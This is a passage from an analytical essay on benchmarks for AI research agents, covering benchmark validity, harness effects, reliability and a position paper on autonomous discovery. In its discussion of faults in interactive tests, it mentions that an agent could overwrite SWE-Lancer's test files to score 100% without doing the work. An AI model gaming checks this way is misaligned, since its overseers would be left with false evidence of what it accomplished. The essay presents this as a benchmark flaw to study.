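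GPQA and HLE measure something like e but hardly measure c, which depends on whether the agent runs a check and what it does with the result. In software engineering, agents often learn that something is wrong when a test fails. In research, they may have to think of the test themselves, and they often don't. Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of runs and revised a belief in response to a contradictory result in only 26%. The stronger models retrieved better facts and carried out procedures more accurately, but they were not correspondingly better at using evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, so the exact percentages depend on its judgement. Newer agents may well do better.

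The same agents were unreliable when they repeated a task. In the two hardest areas, they had less than a 5% chance of succeeding on every one of four to six attempts. A moderate success rate could explain this, since an agent that succeeds 60% of the time would also have less than a 5% chance of succeeding six times in a row. Giving the agents the first few steps of a successful run hardly helped in these areas. They improved only when they were given nearly the whole solution.

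*ResearchGym* (2026) found the same gap between best and typical results on AI research problems. On one task, an agent using GPT-5 scored 80.4 in its best run of three but averaged 30.8. A laboratory can tolerate this gap if it can identify the good run, for example by measuring the result on new data, but the gap is a much bigger problem when the output is a claim that somebody has to check by hand.

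### Faults in the interactive tests

A test in which the agent has to act should be a better guide to how well it does research than a question-answering test, if the two are equally sound, but interactive benchmarks have more parts that can go wrong. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to find two kinds of fault. A test lacks task validity if an agent can pass without the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. It lacks outcome validity if the grading accepts bad work or rejects good work. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found task-validity faults in seven and outcome-validity faults in seven.

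Some of these faults are large. In τ-bench, where agents handle requests from airline customers, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the right response is to change nothing. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, while an agent using GPT-4o scores 35%. On SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. Faults can also lower scores. Some websites in OSWorld, a test of computer use, had changed since its release, and one agent scored 28 points lower on web browser tasks as a result.

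Scientific benchmarks have problems similar to those in the ten above, none of which is mainly about science. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to compare each task's instructions, reference solution and grading program. In ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 data-analysis tasks, this method found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators later confirmed, although nine specialists had taken part in the original reviews. One task told the agent to use one data file while the reference solution used another. A second asked for drugs written in a chemical notation, but the grader looked for their ordinary names, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. In BIXBench, a bioinformatics test, experts revised the question or answer in 17 of the 50 tasks they re-examined, a rate as bad as the worst estimates for HLE.

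The harness can matter even more than the grading. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the agent must work out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in a standard harness, which let it carry forward only its own notes. It scored 99.9% in a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations. With low reasoning effort, the two scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. OpenAI had already found that the same two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

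This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that the harness explained only 1.5% of the variation in scientific tasks, because that study compared two fairly similar harnesses, both of which kept a running record of the agent's observations. The ARC-AGI-3 harnesses differed in what the model could remember, and an agent that forgets why it ruled out a hypothesis may have to test it again. Reasoning effort also makes a large difference. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on Artificial Analysis' main index at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, which cost a tenth as much. A research group that can't afford the highest setting should not expect the published score.

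Interactive tests also tend to be small because each task is expensive to build and run. With 70 tasks, a score of 60% has a 95% margin of error of up to 11 points either way, compared with about 3 points for a test of 1,000 questions. This noise makes it harder to tell whether question-answering scores predict research ability. Even if HLE-Diamond measured that ability perfectly, its ranking of the top few models would agree poorly with the ranking from a noisy test.

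The worlds in these tests are usually simpler than a laboratory. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and aren't as open-ended as the real world. Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels, so it can evidently explore an unfamiliar system efficiently. This result is better evidence of that ability than any GPQA score. But the games don't break down, give noisy readings or require the player to decide what is worth discovering.

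Testing agents on a real instrument doesn't fully solve the problem either. Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, tested 105 versions of an agent on 53 tasks with an X-ray microscope. The versions differed in the model, the number of cooperating agents and the documents they could consult. Johnson and Abshire then trained a program to predict which runs would pass, and scored it by how often it rated a successful run above a failed one. Guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 0.78 for new versions of the agent on familiar tasks, but only 0.55 for tasks it had not seen.

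The program had no way to learn how hard a new task is, which may explain part of that failure, so the result doesn't prove that the best agent changes from one task to the next. But it does mean that a laboratory can't assume the agent that did best on existing tasks will also be the best for a new one, even on the same microscope. The agents still did useful work, such as centring a sample, choosing the exposure and producing a three-dimensional scan. They were least reliable at counting defects in the scan, which required them to write their own analysis code.

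### Are scientific benchmarks valid evidence of discovery?

In a May 2026 position paper, *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues argue that AI agents are not built to choose a problem, form and revise hypotheses, run experiments and report the results without meaningful human involvement. They accept that agents are already useful assistants, and they exempt mathematics from their argument because a proof checker can detect an agent's mistake within seconds. Making a new material, by contrast, can take months, and the result still needs interpreting.

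They object to benchmarks for two reasons. First, a high score may not reflect the ability the test is supposed to measure. They cite models that got top scores on questions about chest X-rays without seeing the X-rays. Second, the tasks don't resemble scientific work. Many benchmarks reward one correct prediction, while a scientist uses each result to decide what to ask next. If a promising battery material conducts ions much worse in the laboratory than in a simulation, a chemist may learn that the simulation left something out. An agent rewarded only when simulation and experiment agree may just discard the material.

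Bisht and colleagues also asked 12 models to propose hypotheses that would extend published papers. For papers on materials, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. A question-answering benchmark can't detect this lack of variety, because good models should all agree when a question has one right answer. In research, similar hypotheses could lead many laboratories to try the same thing.

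The narrower claim, that a high score on these tests doesn't establish that an agent can make discoveries autonomously, seems right, and HLE's makers said much the same about their exam. But a score can still help predict that ability, as the correlations between benchmarks suggest. The description of benchmarks as mostly single predictions is also out of date. DiscoverPhysics, EurekaBench and the simulated heat experiments all require an agent to choose experiments and respond to the results, although none lets it choose the problem or work in a physical laboratory.

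The paper's claim that larger models and better harnesses won't be enough is harder to support. Much of its evidence about how agents handle results comes from Ríos-García and colleagues, who tested three models from 2025 or earlier. In the heat experiments with missing physics, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranges usually missed the true value, while Claude Fable 5.2's almost always contained it. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic made this improvement without the redesign that Bisht and colleagues consider necessary. The evidence is also less independent than it looks, because N. M. Anoop Krishnan co-authored the position paper, the 25,000-run study and the atomic force microscope study.

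They anticipate the reply that AI has already made major contributions, such as AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures. They answer that people chose the problem and decided what would count as success. That is a fair description of AlphaFold, but no ordinary benchmark could meet this standard, since a benchmark has to supply the task and a way of grading it. Even a perfect score on a much better test would not answer this objection.
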